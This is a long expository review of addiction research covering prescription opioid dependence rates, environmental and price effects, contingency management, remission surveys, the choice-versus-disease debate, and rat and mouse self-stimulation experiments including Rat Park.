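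Suppose a man takes his pills for longer than he intended because his back still hurts, and he has given up fishing. He spends hours each month getting to the clinic and the pharmacy, and he craves the next dose when the pain returns. Under the standard criteria, he may have four symptoms and a moderate disorder. The adjusted criteria count these symptoms only if he has a reason other than pain, such as getting high, sleeping, feeling less depressed or avoiding withdrawal, so he has no disorder if pain is his only reason.

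The National Center for Health Research, a US research and advocacy group, objected that the adjustment and the focus on moderate and severe cases let the manufacturers turn a disturbing 22.5% into a small number. It pointed out that a mild disorder is already harmful and can get worse. But the adjustment has some evidence behind it from an earlier study, in which the researchers tested the interview on patients from pain clinics and addiction clinics. The adjusted criteria gave more consistent results when interviewers repeated them, and they generally agreed with specialists' judgment. They also lowered the number of cases more among the pain patients than among the addiction patients, as expected if they were removing false cases.

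The objection about mild cases is a serious one for doctors. But the adjusted criteria seem better suited to measuring whether people come to want a drug for its own sake, because they leave out people who want their pain to stop. Pain relief is also a powerful reinforcer, though, and a patient may not know whether she keeps taking the drug for that relief or for the drug itself.

The second group, 1,244 people who had started long-term treatment with any strong opioid, had similar results. Under the standard criteria, 14.8% developed some disorder and 3.4% developed a moderate or severe one. The adjusted figure for moderate or severe cases was 1.6%. A separate survey covered 1,212 people who had already been on opioids for at least a year. Under the standard criteria, 27.1% had some disorder and 6.3% had a moderate or severe one, or 2.7% after the adjustment. That survey couldn't include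 people whose doctors had stopped prescribing because of trouble in the first year.

### Which patients were at risk?

A personal history of addiction was the most consistent predictor. In the second group, people who had once had a disorder involving alcohol or another drug had nearly ten times the odds of a new opioid use disorder, under the adjusted criteria. That group had only 18 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 31 times. Among the long-term users in the survey, men had about four times women's odds, also with a wide margin of error. People with depression or post-traumatic stress had problems more often, but many of these links weakened once the researchers accounted for other differences.

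Dose did not clearly predict the disorder, although with so few cases the research could easily have missed an effect. Dose did predict overdose. In a companion study of 220,249 long-term patients, the FDA reports that about 1.5% of those with private insurance or in a managed-care plan overdosed within five years, compared with 4% of those on Medicaid. About one in six first overdoses was fatal. Some overdoses may have involved heroin or fentanyl bought after the prescriptions ended, and others may have been suicides. About 80% of the patients left the study during follow-up, perhaps often because they changed insurers, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

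In July 2025 the FDA required manufacturers to add the results of both studies to the labels of opioid painkillers and to delete a phrase about an "extended treatment period", which might have suggested that indefinite use had been shown to be safe and effective. The new labels also give stronger warnings about high doses and stopping suddenly.

These figures apply to people who stay on opioids for months, a small minority of those who receive them. Of 3,498 eligible patients, 2,388 enrolled in the year-long study. Those who agreed to long interviews about their drug use may have had fewer problems than those who declined. The study also excluded anyone already diagnosed with opioid use disorder.

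### A small risk multiplied

Suppose that doctors start 20 million people on an opioid in a year, and that 0.5% of them become dependent as a result. That would be 100,000 new cases. By comparison, about 170,000 Americans tried heroin for the first time in 2016. If 30% of them became dependent, as the estimate for new users implies, that would be 51,000 people. In this example, prescribed opioids are sixty times less likely than heroin to cause dependence in each user, but they would produce about twice as many cases because so many more people take them.

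The total number of cases depends heavily on the rate. Among 20 million patients, there would be about 6,700 cases at the rate in Porter and Jick's letter, one in 3,000, and 940,000 at the 2018 meta-analysis's rate of 4.7%. Yet a doctor who starts 100 patients a year on opioids could hardly tell a low rate from a moderate one. At 0.5% there would be one new case every two years, and at one in 3,000 there would be one every thirty years. If the patient went to somebody else for help, the doctor might never hear of it. This may be one reason so many doctors found the letter believable.

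### From pills to heroin

Patients who become dependent sometimes move on to heroin, which can be cheaper and easier to get. It is difficult to judge from heroin users' histories how often this happens, because even if every heroin user had started with pills, it could still be rare for pill users to go on to heroin.

In *Predictors of transition to heroin use*, Carlson, Nahhas and colleagues instead recruited young people who took prescription opioids illicitly but had never been dependent on them or tried heroin. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, they were 18 to 23 years old and lived in Columbus, Ohio. Over three years, 27 (7.5%) of the 362 who came back for interviews tried heroin. By then, those 27 had been taking the pills for about six years on average.

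Those who usually sniffed the pills, or otherwise took them without swallowing, went on to heroin at more than six times the rate of the others. Those who took the pills to get high, and not to treat a health problem, did so at almost five times the rate of the rest. These ratios are rough because only 27 people went on to heroin, and a person who crushes and sniffs pills may already be more drawn to drugs. None of these people were taking the pills as a doctor directed, so the share of ordinary patients who move on to heroin is probably well below 7.5%.

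### Why do patients fare better than the soldiers?

More than half of the soldiers who tried heroin in Vietnam became addicted, compared with a few per cent of patients. Part of this gap exists because Robins treated withdrawal as a sign of addiction, while the FDA's researchers ignored it in patients who took their opioids as prescribed. If withdrawal were the only criterion, the addiction rate would be higher among long-term patients than among the soldiers.

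The rest of the difference probably has several causes. The soldiers smoked or sniffed a nearly pure drug whenever they liked. Patients mostly swallow tablets, which act more slowly, and get a fixed number at fixed intervals. About half of the FDA's patients were 60 or older, while the soldiers were very young men. Many patients also feel no high, only less pain and perhaps some nausea, though people who find their first dose unpleasant can still become dependent.

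The evidence from patients therefore supports Turner's claim that exposure to a strong reinforcer doesn't guarantee that a person will pursue it. It is weaker evidence for his explanation, that existing values keep people away from such rewards. A soldier with $6 could take as much heroin as he wanted, but a patient with a week's supply of tablets would have to deceive a doctor or find a dealer to get more. Many patients may stop when the prescription runs out without having to choose between the drug and the other things in their lives.

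## How much do supply, company and other rewards matter?

Surroundings strongly affect how much people use drugs. When Americans on disability benefits moved to a state where heavy opioid use was more common, their rate of heavy use rose by more than half of the difference between the two states within five years. In clinics, more patients stay off cocaine if they earn $10 or $15 a day for doing so.

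Surroundings could affect whether people try a drug, whether those who try it become dependent, and whether dependent people stop. These are separate claims, since a shortage of pills might prevent thousands of people from trying them without changing the risk of dependence for those who do. The evidence is strong that surroundings affect trying and stopping, but weaker for becoming dependent, because few studies include diagnoses.

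### Moving to another state

When soldiers came home from Vietnam, the price and purity of drugs, the company they kept and the law all changed at once. People who move within one country provide a narrower test. In *What Drives Risky Prescription Opioid Use?*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Li (2024) used the prescription records of about 3 million people who received federal disability insurance between 2006 and 2019. They counted people as risky users if their prescriptions averaged more than the equivalent of 120 mg of morphine a day in any quarter of the year. In an average year, about 4% of the people who moved between states were risky users.

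Movers closed about 28% of the gap in heavy use between their old and new states within a year, and 57% within five years. If 2% of recipients were risky users in one state and 5.5% in another, moving from the first to the second would raise a person's risk by about 1 percentage point after one year and 2 points after five. Moves in the other direction lowered the risk by a similar amount. Heavy use therefore depends on more than the person, since moving changed it, and on more than how easily users can get pills, since movers didn't match their new neighbours almost at once.

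People who moved to high-use states already used somewhat more than their old neighbours. Finkelstein and her colleagues accounted for this by comparing each person's use before and after the move, and they found little sign that it had been rising beforehand. New jobs can't explain much of the change, because people on disability insurance are allowed to earn very little. An event such as a divorce could cause both a move and heavier drug use, but it would distort the result only if it led people to move to high-use states more often than to low-use ones.

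People who had taken opioids in the year before the move changed their use immediately, presumably because pills had become easier or harder to get. Those who hadn't showed little or no immediate change, but their risk rose gradually in high-use states. This is the best evidence here that surroundings affect who becomes dependent, as well as how much existing users take. In the paper's model, local influences on entering and leaving addiction mattered 2.5 times as much over the 14 years as local influences on availability.

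However, the model uses prescriptions to measure addiction, so a woman who takes a high dose for severe pain and has no other problem counts as a risky user, while a man who buys heroin doesn't. Some people who moved to stricter states may have replaced pills with illegal drugs. But the places with the worst results for prescription opioids in the model also had more opioid poisonings, counting those from illegal drugs, so this switching probably doesn't cancel out the whole effect.

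### Prescriptions in triplicate

The supply of a drug can differ between places for reasons unrelated to how much people there want it. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, doctors in California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had to write prescriptions for strong opioids on a state form with three copies, one of which went to a monitoring agency. Doctors found the forms a nuisance and disliked the scrutiny. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) obtained internal documents of the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, that suggest it marketed the drug less in these states.

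In the years after the launch, these five states received less than half as much OxyContin as the others. Their rates of overdose deaths had been higher than the other states' but soon became lower. Alpert and her colleagues estimate that if the other states had also had the forms in 1996, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths up to 2017, and 45% fewer involving opioids. They found no similar pattern in suicides and alcohol deaths, the other "deaths of despair", so a general difference in hardship is an unlikely explanation.

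All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, but their death rates continued to grow more slowly. In Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped similar forms two years before the launch, death rates followed the same course as in states that had never used them. Alpert and her colleagues conclude that the lasting difference came from the lack of early marketing, not from cautious habits the forms left behind, though the comparison with states that had dropped the forms before the launch includes only two states.

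The forms mainly affected how many people took the drug at all. We can't tell from death rates whether patients who took OxyContin were less likely to become dependent in New York than in Ohio. But cutting supply later doesn't simply undo the effects of plentiful supply. When Purdue replaced OxyContin in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse, deaths involving heroin and fentanyl increased more in the states that had received more of the original.

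Laws against "pill mills", clinics that hand out opioid prescriptions freely, also did more good if they came early. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced risky use by about 4% in the 11 states that adopted them during the study period, but would have reduced it by 30% over the same years if those states had enacted them in 1996. Dean Li, one of Finkelstein's co-authors, attributes much of the laws' effect to fewer people becoming addicted (MIT, *Study reveals the role of geography in the opioid crisis*).

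### When Australia ran short of heroin

Australia's heroin supply suddenly shrank in January 2001. The price rose, purity fell, and people who injected heroin said it was harder to find. Opioid deaths among Australians aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed near that level for the next three years (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006, *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"*).

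Regular injectors took heroin less often, and some replaced it with cocaine in New South Wales and with amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria. *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2005) reports that the rise in cocaine use in Sydney was large but temporary. Deaths from stimulants rose slightly, but deaths from opioids fell by much more.

Many of these people were already dependent, and they still responded to price. Deaths fell by about 65%, but this does not mean that 65% of users stopped. A person who injects weaker heroin just as often is less likely to die of it, and treatment was widely available in Australia at the time.

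Two critics, Dietze and Fitzgerald, argued that the market was only returning to normal after an unusual glut in the late 1990s. Even if they are right, heroin became scarcer within a month, and the harm fell as it did. Police operations probably helped cause the shortage. In 2000 the authorities seized more than 1,000 kg, or about 30% of estimated annual consumption, and arrested important traffickers. Few countries could easily copy this, because Australia is isolated and a few networks controlled its heroin imports.

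### Friends and family

People who use drugs tend to have friends who use drugs. Friends may encourage them to start, but people who already like drugs may also look for friends who do too, and everybody in the group may live where drugs are cheap. We can't separate these explanations just by comparing people whose friends use drugs with those whose friends don't. Finkelstein and colleagues can't separate them either, because their estimate of the effect of place includes the influence of new neighbours.

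One solution is for researchers to decide what company people get, as they did in the 1970s in residential laboratories where they controlled almost everything in a drinker's surroundings. Acuff, MacKillop and Murphy (2023), in *A contextualized reinforcer pathology approach to addiction*, report that people drank less when they could spend time with others only if they drank moderately. The drinkers hadn't chosen their companions, so their taste in friends can't explain the result. The experiments show that company can compete with alcohol, but not how often moderate drinkers become dependent because their friends drink.

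Other people can also be a source of supply. Alpert and colleagues cite research in which greater access to opioids through Medicare increased both overdose deaths and the number of pills that reached people without prescriptions. The cause was a change in public insurance, not anyone's choice of friends. The extra pills affected people without prescriptions more as a lower price would than as persuasion would.

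Families seem to matter most when people quit. The psychologist Gene Heyman of Boston College notes that former addicts often say they gave up drugs to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to stop embarrassing their families. He adds that single people stay addicted longer (evidence reviewed in Heyman 2013, *Addiction and Choice*). This fits Turner and Byrnes's view that people protect what they already value. But drug use can end a marriage, so some people may be single because of their addiction, and people who have recovered may remember their motives as nobler than they were.

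### Price, delay and alternatives

Behavioural economists try to explain these effects with a single theory, in which a drug has no fixed power over a person. How much someone uses depends on what the drug costs, what else is available and how long the person must wait for it. Acuff and colleagues base this account partly on the matching law, a rule that psychologists first found in pigeons. It states that an individual divides its behaviour between activities in proportion to the reinforcement that each provides:

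share of behaviour = reinforcement from that activity ÷ reinforcement from all activities.

Suppose a man gets 60 units of reinforcement a week, 30 of them from drinking. The rule predicts that drinking will take up half of his behaviour. If a new job and new friends add another 60 units, drinking's share falls to a quarter (30 of 120), even though he likes alcohol as much as before.

Delay matters because a drug works within minutes, whereas the rewards of sobriety may take months. People's choices fit the following formula fairly well:

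present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay),

where *k* is larger for more impatient people. Take *k* as 0.2 per day, and suppose the man can either drink on Friday, which is worth 40 to him, or stay sober and receive something worth 100 ten days later. On Friday the later reward is worth 100 ÷ 3, or about 33, so he drinks. But ten days before that Friday, the drink was worth about 13 to him and the later reward 20, so he sincerely planned to stay sober. An agent that discounts rewards by a fixed 10% per day, like the one in Turner's cocaine example, would choose the drink on both dates. The formula can therefore explain why people keep breaking resolutions that they meant.

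Laboratory choices between a drug and money support the main predictions. In one experiment that Acuff and his colleagues describe, drinkers who were not in treatment chose alcohol 42% of the time when the alternative was 2 cents, and 29% of the time when it was 10 cents. When they had to wait two or eight weeks for the money, they chose alcohol more often. In another experiment people chose between cocaine and $6, and took more cocaine as the dose on offer increased. Researchers have found similar effects with cannabis and heroin.

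These choices involve small sums, and people may behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. Outside the laboratory, people who get little enjoyment from anything else tend to use more alcohol, tobacco and illicit drugs, but heavy use also makes people lose jobs and hobbies, so the lack of enjoyment could be a result of the drug use. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this correlation for Byrnes's claim about reward buttons, that a reward influences behavior more when fewer other rewards compete with it. They don't test his more extreme case, a learner with no competing rewards.

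### Paying people to stay off drugs

Contingency management applies the same idea to treatment. A patient gives regular urine samples and receives a voucher, a prize or cash for each one free of the drug. Psychiatric News (2021) reports on a review of 74 studies with more than 10,000 adults, all of whom were also taking medication for opioid use disorder. Participants could earn about $10 to $15 a day on average.

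The review *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* found a fairly large effect on abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine. About 76% of patients who could earn payments did better than the average patient who could not, compared with the 50% expected if payments had no effect. For illicit opioids, the figure was 72%. But an earlier review, *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction* (Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues, 2017), found no evidence that payments reduced the use of illicit opiates alone, although they reduced the use of cocaine and tobacco. The benefit is therefore less certain for heroin than for cocaine.

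Some of the benefit lasts after the payments stop. In *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*, Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) found that patients who had received payments did better than those given other treatments for up to a year afterwards. The Center for Health Care Strategies, a US policy organisation, says the 23 randomised trials they analysed showed a 22% advantage at a typical follow-up of 24 weeks, which is best read as 22% higher odds of abstinence. If 40% of the other patients were abstinent by then, about 45% of those who had received payments would be.

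That is much smaller than the effect during treatment, but paying for longer helps. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which people on methadone had either 12 or 36 weeks to earn payments for avoiding cocaine. Between weeks 24 and 36, those who could still earn payments gave more cocaine-free samples than those whose payments had ended. For many patients, the payments seem to reduce drug use while they last, without permanently removing the drug's appeal.

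Payments may also save lives. The Eisenberg Family Depression Center at the University of Michigan reports that US veterans with stimulant problems had a 41% lower risk of dying if they received contingency management. According to NEJM Clinician, the study compared 1,481 veterans who started the treatment with 1,481 similar veterans who did not. The study did not assign veterans at random, so those who were healthier or more determined to recover may have been more likely to sign up.

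Addicted doctors in monitoring programmes have much more to lose. In the United States, a doctor typically goes through treatment and then gives urine samples at random times for about five years. A doctor who fails a test can lose their medical licence. Most doctors who return to work under these programmes stay abstinent for years, a much better result than ordinary clinics achieve.

Doctors are not typical patients, however. They have long educations, high incomes and careers to return to, and Heyman lists more schooling and higher income among the predictors of quitting in general. They also often get longer and better treatment, and unlike unemployed patients, they can be threatened with losing their jobs. Without a similar group of unmonitored doctors, nobody can tell how much of their success is due to the threat to their licences.

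### How long does dependence last?

If other rewards draw people away from drugs, many should stop as they find work, marry and have children. In surveys of the general population, most do. Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, analysed the answers of people in NESARC who had been dependent at some time in their lives:

| Drug | Half were in remission after | In remission after 10 years | In remission after 15 years |
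|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 79% | 89% |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 69% | 81% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 40% | 49% |
| Nicotine | 30 years | 20% | 28% |

Dependence usually begins at about 20, so most people who become dependent on cocaine or cannabis no longer are by 30. Dependence on alcohol or nicotine, which are legal, lasts much longer. We would expect this if price, law and disapproval affect when people stop, but the drugs also differ in many other ways.

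Few of these people can have recovered because of treatment at a clinic. Only 16% of those dependent on illicit drugs at the time of the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups and religious counselling.

Remission here means having had fewer than three symptoms for at least a year, so it includes people who still take the drug and people who have switched to another. People in remission may also have other health problems. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports that in a Canadian survey, 72% of people who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission, but only 53% were free of all the mental illnesses and addictions the survey covered, compared with 92% of people who had never been dependent on cannabis.

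The table doesn't include heroin. The closest evidence is on prescription opioids. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time prescription drug use disorders* (Blanco, Secades-Villa and colleagues, 2013) had a sample that included 521 people who had abused or been dependent on these drugs. Half of the cases had ended within four to five years, about as quickly as dependence on cocaine.

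### Do the surveys miss the worst cases?

Deaths and imprisonment remove some of the worst cases from these surveys too, and Heyman calculated how much this could affect the remission rate. Suppose a survey finds 100 people who were once dependent, 80 of whom are in remission. If it missed another 25 people and none of them had stopped, the true remission rate would be 80 out of 125, or 64%. If half of them had stopped, it would be 74%. For the true rate to be as low as 20%, the survey would have to have missed 300 people, none of whom had stopped.

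This answer is convincing for illicit drugs as a whole, but less so for heroin and fentanyl, which kill a larger share of their users. The surveys were also done before fentanyl became common, so recovery rates may be lower now because fewer people live long enough to recover.

Faulty memory probably biases the figures in the other direction. A man who recovered from cocaine dependence in his twenties but has forgotten he was ever dependent is left out of the calculation. People who hide current symptoms have the opposite effect. Some of those in remission will also relapse. Heyman looked for studies that had checked on treated patients at least three times, and found that the share in remission generally rose from one check to the next. That would be hard to explain if most recoveries were brief, though some people may still alternate between remission and relapse.

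Another objection is that the diagnosis mixes mild cases, which end quickly, with severe ones, which rarely end. Heyman replies that about the same proportion of the people who were still dependent recovered each year, however long they had been dependent. For cocaine, it was roughly 16%. Suppose instead that half of dependent people had a 30% chance of recovering each year and the other half had a 3% chance. In the first year, 16.5% would recover. Ten years later, nearly all the mild cases would be gone and the yearly rate would be about 4%, but the rate in the survey did not fall like this.

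But few people were still dependent on cocaine after ten or fifteen years, so the later rates are imprecise. In Heyman's own figures, half of the white Americans who became dependent on cocaine had recovered after about three years, compared with about eight years for black Americans. A steady average can therefore hide large differences in people's prospects. About 5% of those who became dependent on cocaine were still dependent well into their forties.

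Even so, most dependent people do not stay dependent, which counts against Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's picture of lasting single-mindedness.

### Is addiction a choice or a disease?

Many experts describe addiction as a chronic brain disease. Charles O'Brien and Thomas McLellan, whom Heyman quotes, group it with disorders that need "long-term or lifelong treatment", and others compare it to diabetes or asthma. Supporters of this view point out that drugs change the brain, that the risk of addiction is partly inherited, and that people keep using drugs despite terrible consequences.

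Heyman argues that addiction is a disorder of choice. People give up drugs because of money, the law and their families, whereas nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease for such reasons. He adds that all learning changes the brain, so a brain change alone does not make an action involuntary. An inherited tendency doesn't make it involuntary either, since identical twins resemble each other in their religious and political beliefs more than fraternal twins do. And if drugs steadily damaged people's ability to stop, long-term users should be less likely to recover each year than recent ones, but the survey does not show this.

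Heyman argues that people choose something so harmful because they compare only tonight's options. Suppose a woman took a drug on *n* of her last ten evenings. Tonight the drug is worth 10 − 0.6*n* to her and anything else is worth 7 − 0.6*n*, because heavy use spoils both. The drug is always better by 3, so she takes it every night and ends up with evenings worth 4. If she never took it, they would be worth 7. She can get stuck this way even if no single choice looks like a mistake and her will is undamaged.

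The best reply for the disease view is that a disease can be temporary and can respond to incentives. Many children grow out of asthma, and people with diabetes manage it better if they have money and a supportive family. People who were dependent on cocaine for four years also presumably had good reasons to stop throughout that time, so the delay suggests that something made stopping unusually hard.

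Contingency management rules out the strongest version of the disease view, which holds that patients are unable to refuse cocaine. If that were true, paying them $15 a day could not help them abstain. But it doesn't show that their self-control is normal, because some patients keep using cocaine even when they are paid not to, and many relapse when the money stops. For most dependent people, the evidence supports the view that control is weakened but still responds to the other rewards available to them.

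Heyman's account also exposes a gap in Turner's explanation of why people avoid addictive drugs. No single evening of drug use would do much to change how much the woman in Turner's example cares about her dog, so her love for the dog gives her a reason to abstain only if she thinks of all the evenings as one decision.

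## What do animal experiments show about direct access to reward?

Rats and mice will press a lever thousands of times to stimulate their own brains, but most rats choose sweet water over cocaine when offered both. In animal experiments, unlike the human cases, researchers choose which subjects get a drug and for how long, so self-selection can't distort the results. They can also activate the brain's reward system without any drug, which is closer to wireheading than anything the soldiers or patients did. And because rats can't be warned about cocaine, their behaviour shows how a learner responds to a strong reinforcer without advice.

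### Electrodes in the brain

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and pressed a button to give it quarter-second pulses of current as it wandered around an open space. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954), rats could press a lever to deliver the current themselves, and they did so repeatedly. They pressed it about as often as they would for natural rewards, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*.

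In later experiments, some rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Their response depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation from 36, avoided it from 11 and showed no clear response to the other 29.

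Olds and Milner counted lever presses and did not make their rats choose between stimulation and food, so their experiment does not show that the rats forgot to eat, as popular accounts often say. A teaching text from ENS Lyon, a French university, claims that a rat that discovers the lever no longer takes time to eat, and that exactly the same thing happens when people take drugs. This story better fits a 1965 experiment in which Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats only one hour a day to press for food or for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the hour on stimulation and starved, while rats with electrodes in the septal area, which Olds and Milner had used, kept eating. Rats that can get both all day generally eat, sleep and maintain their weight.

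Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to self-injected cocaine or heroin for 30 days, and 90% of the rats on cocaine died, compared with 36% of those on heroin. Aigner and Balster (1978) offered monkeys a choice between cocaine and food for eight days. The monkeys almost always chose cocaine, and they lost weight. However, cocaine suppresses appetite, so an animal that ignores food after a dose may not be hungry.

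Very few people have been able to stimulate their own brains. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man who pressed a button about 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. At times she asked her relatives to limit her access to it. These cases show that direct stimulation can take over a person's life, but doctors are more likely to publish striking cases than dull ones, so nobody can estimate from them how often it would.

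### Which rats become compulsive?

A rat that presses for cocaine is not necessarily addicted. Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, therefore looked for three signs that resemble human symptoms:

- the rat keeps trying to get cocaine when a signal shows that none is available
- it works unusually hard for each dose
- it keeps taking cocaine when an electric shock to the feet comes with it

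CBS News reported that the rats had access to cocaine for about three months, whereas animal studies of drug use normally lasted 10 to 30 days. Only a small proportion showed all three signs, and those rats were also the most likely to return to cocaine after a period without it. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* reports that the proportion was 20% after 100 days of cocaine, and that the pattern had not appeared after 40 days.

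That is close to the share of human cocaine users who become dependent, but the resemblance depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. In *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a rat met a criterion if it scored above the 60th percentile, so about 40% of the rats met each one by definition. If the three scores were independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, would meet all three, or about 3 of the 43 rats. If the scores always rose and fell together, 40% would, or about 17 rats. The actual number was 8 (19%), so the signs do tend to occur in the same animals.

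*Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* reported a similar result using a statistical method that grouped rats by how much they resembled one another. 18% of the rats fell into a group that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. Genes seemed to explain little of the difference between these rats and the others.

These experiments also help determine whether frequent use causes addiction or only results from it, which surveys could not do. *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals* (Ahmed, 2012) reviews experiments in which researchers gave similar rats access to cocaine for either one hour a day or at least six. About 12% of the rats with one hour of access increased their intake over time, compared with about 70% of those with longer access. Since the researchers set the hours, the longer access must have caused the difference. This supports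 Byrnes's view that repeated contact with a reward makes animals pursue it more strongly, at least when they have little else to do.

### Mice that control their own dopamine cells

Electrodes activate every kind of cell near the tip. A newer method, optogenetics, uses a virus to make one kind of cell respond to light. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues used it on dopamine cells in the midbrains of mice. When a mouse pressed a lever, a laser turned on five seconds later and made these cells fire in short bursts.

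Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, trained mice to press a lever that stimulated their dopamine neurons with a laser. All the mice learned quickly, and by the end of training they were reaching the daily limit of 80 stimulations in under an hour. The study found that mice don't get full of such stimulation as they do of food. When each stimulation required more presses, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed. They stimulated themselves much less after an injection of cocaine, as if the drug had already supplied some of what they were after. A month after their last session, they still pressed the lever eagerly, although it now turned on only a light that had accompanied the laser.

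Pascoli's group then paired every third reward with a half-second foot shock. They repeated the test with cocaine and with sugar water. They tested another group of mice with cocaine in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022).

| Reward | Mice tested | Persisted despite the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 |
| Cocaine (2015) | 22 | 5 (23%) |
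| Cocaine (2022) | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Stimulation of dopamine cells | 34 | 23 (68%) |

In the 2015 experiments, mice counted as persisting if they kept more than 80% of their usual rate. Nearly all the others cut their rate by more than 80%. In a later experiment on dopamine-cell stimulation in 109 mice, more than half persisted.

A more direct reward seems to produce more compulsion. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine cells may be much more addictive than any drug, perhaps because it works faster. Cocaine also raises serotonin, another chemical messenger, which may counteract some of dopamine's effects. But the laser differs from cocaine in speed, strength and selectivity, and the 2015 experiment used only one dose of each in the shock test. It therefore can't show which difference matters, or whether a larger dose of cocaine would have produced as much compulsion as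 the laser.

The finding that no mice kept pressing for sugar despite the shocks is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had chosen a shock just strong enough to stop mice from doing so, and these mice had plenty of food. A starving mouse might well accept shocks for a meal without being addicted.

The mice were genetically similar and had the same training, but they split into two groups. Before the shocks began, both groups stimulated themselves equally often and were willing to work about equally hard for it. The only warning sign was that, by the end of training, the mice that would later persist were more impatient, pressing more often during the five-second wait for the laser, when pressing did nothing. This difference was absent in the first few sessions, so at least part of their vulnerability seems to have developed during training.

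Pascoli's group also changed how many mice persisted. The mice that persisted had overactive cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps weigh benefits against harms. When the researchers gave 16 mice a drug that quietened these cells, 5 persisted. When they later tested the same mice without the drug, 14 did. The mice had had more practice by the second test, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, the result supports Turner's reply to Gray that a designer who understood why individuals differ could make the tendency much smaller. The designer would need to look inside the system, because how much the mice pressed the lever before the shocks began did not predict which ones would persist.

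### Sweet water or cocaine?

In most of these experiments the animal could either take the reward or sit in an empty box. Ahmed and his colleagues gave rats a second reward to choose from. A rat first tries a lever that delivers cocaine and another that delivers water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. It then gets at least eight choices between them, usually ten minutes apart, and each time it takes one reward it loses the other. The gaps let each dose of cocaine wear off, because cocaine can make a rat less willing to drink.

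Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, found that 94% of rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of increasing cocaine use reversed the preference. Across the group's later experiments, at most about 15% of rats preferred cocaine, even among the heaviest users.

The same kind of rat can look addicted or not depending on the test. Ahmed reports that among rats with long daily access to cocaine, 100% keep taking the drug despite punishment, 70% increase their intake and 15% prefer it to an alternative. The 15% figure is the most relevant to whether a reward displaces everything else, because only that test offers the rat something else.

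Three conditions can change the result:

- **Delay.** Cocaine injected into a vein takes tens of seconds to raise dopamine in the brain, while a sweet taste works almost at once. When Canchy, Girardeau and colleagues (2021) delayed the sweet water to match, rats switched to cocaine.
- **Effort and quality.** Rats also turn to cocaine if the sweet water costs enough extra presses or is barely sweet.
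- **The drug.** In a 2013 experiment from Ahmed's laboratory, the share of rats that preferred heroin to sweet water rose from 11% to 51% as their past heroin use increased. No such rise occurred with cocaine.

The result for delay makes the 94% figure somewhat less reassuring. Most rats may have rejected cocaine because it acted slowly, and a direct reward such as the laser could act much faster. Nobody in these experiments offered rats a choice between sweet water and stimulation of their dopamine cells.

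The rats' choices also bear on Turner's view that people refuse drugs to protect what they already care about. A rat that turns down cocaine for saccharin has tried both and takes the better or quicker reward. It is presumably not protecting its love of saccharin from future change. Refusing a drug is therefore weak evidence that an agent is guarding its values, because comparing rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

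### Rat Park

The best-known experiments on how companionship affects drug use in rats took place in the late 1970s at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Bruce Alexander and his colleagues built Rat Park, a large enclosure where rats of both sexes lived together, and compared them with rats caged alone. Both groups could drink a morphine solution. Gage and Sumnall (2018) report in *Rat Park* that the rats in the enclosure drank less of it, whether or not they had taken morphine before. Popular accounts have turned this into the claim that loneliness causes addiction and a good life prevents it.

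The Rat Park experiments can't support a strong conclusion. A graduate student in Alexander's laboratory repeated one of them and got no statistically significant result, and Alexander writes that the closing of Rat Park left such questions unresolved. In 1996 Petrie also failed to reproduce the effect and suggested that the rats' genes might explain the different results. The original rats drank their morphine, which is bitter, so how much they took depended partly on the taste. The amount they drank also didn't show whether any of them had lost control of their drug use.

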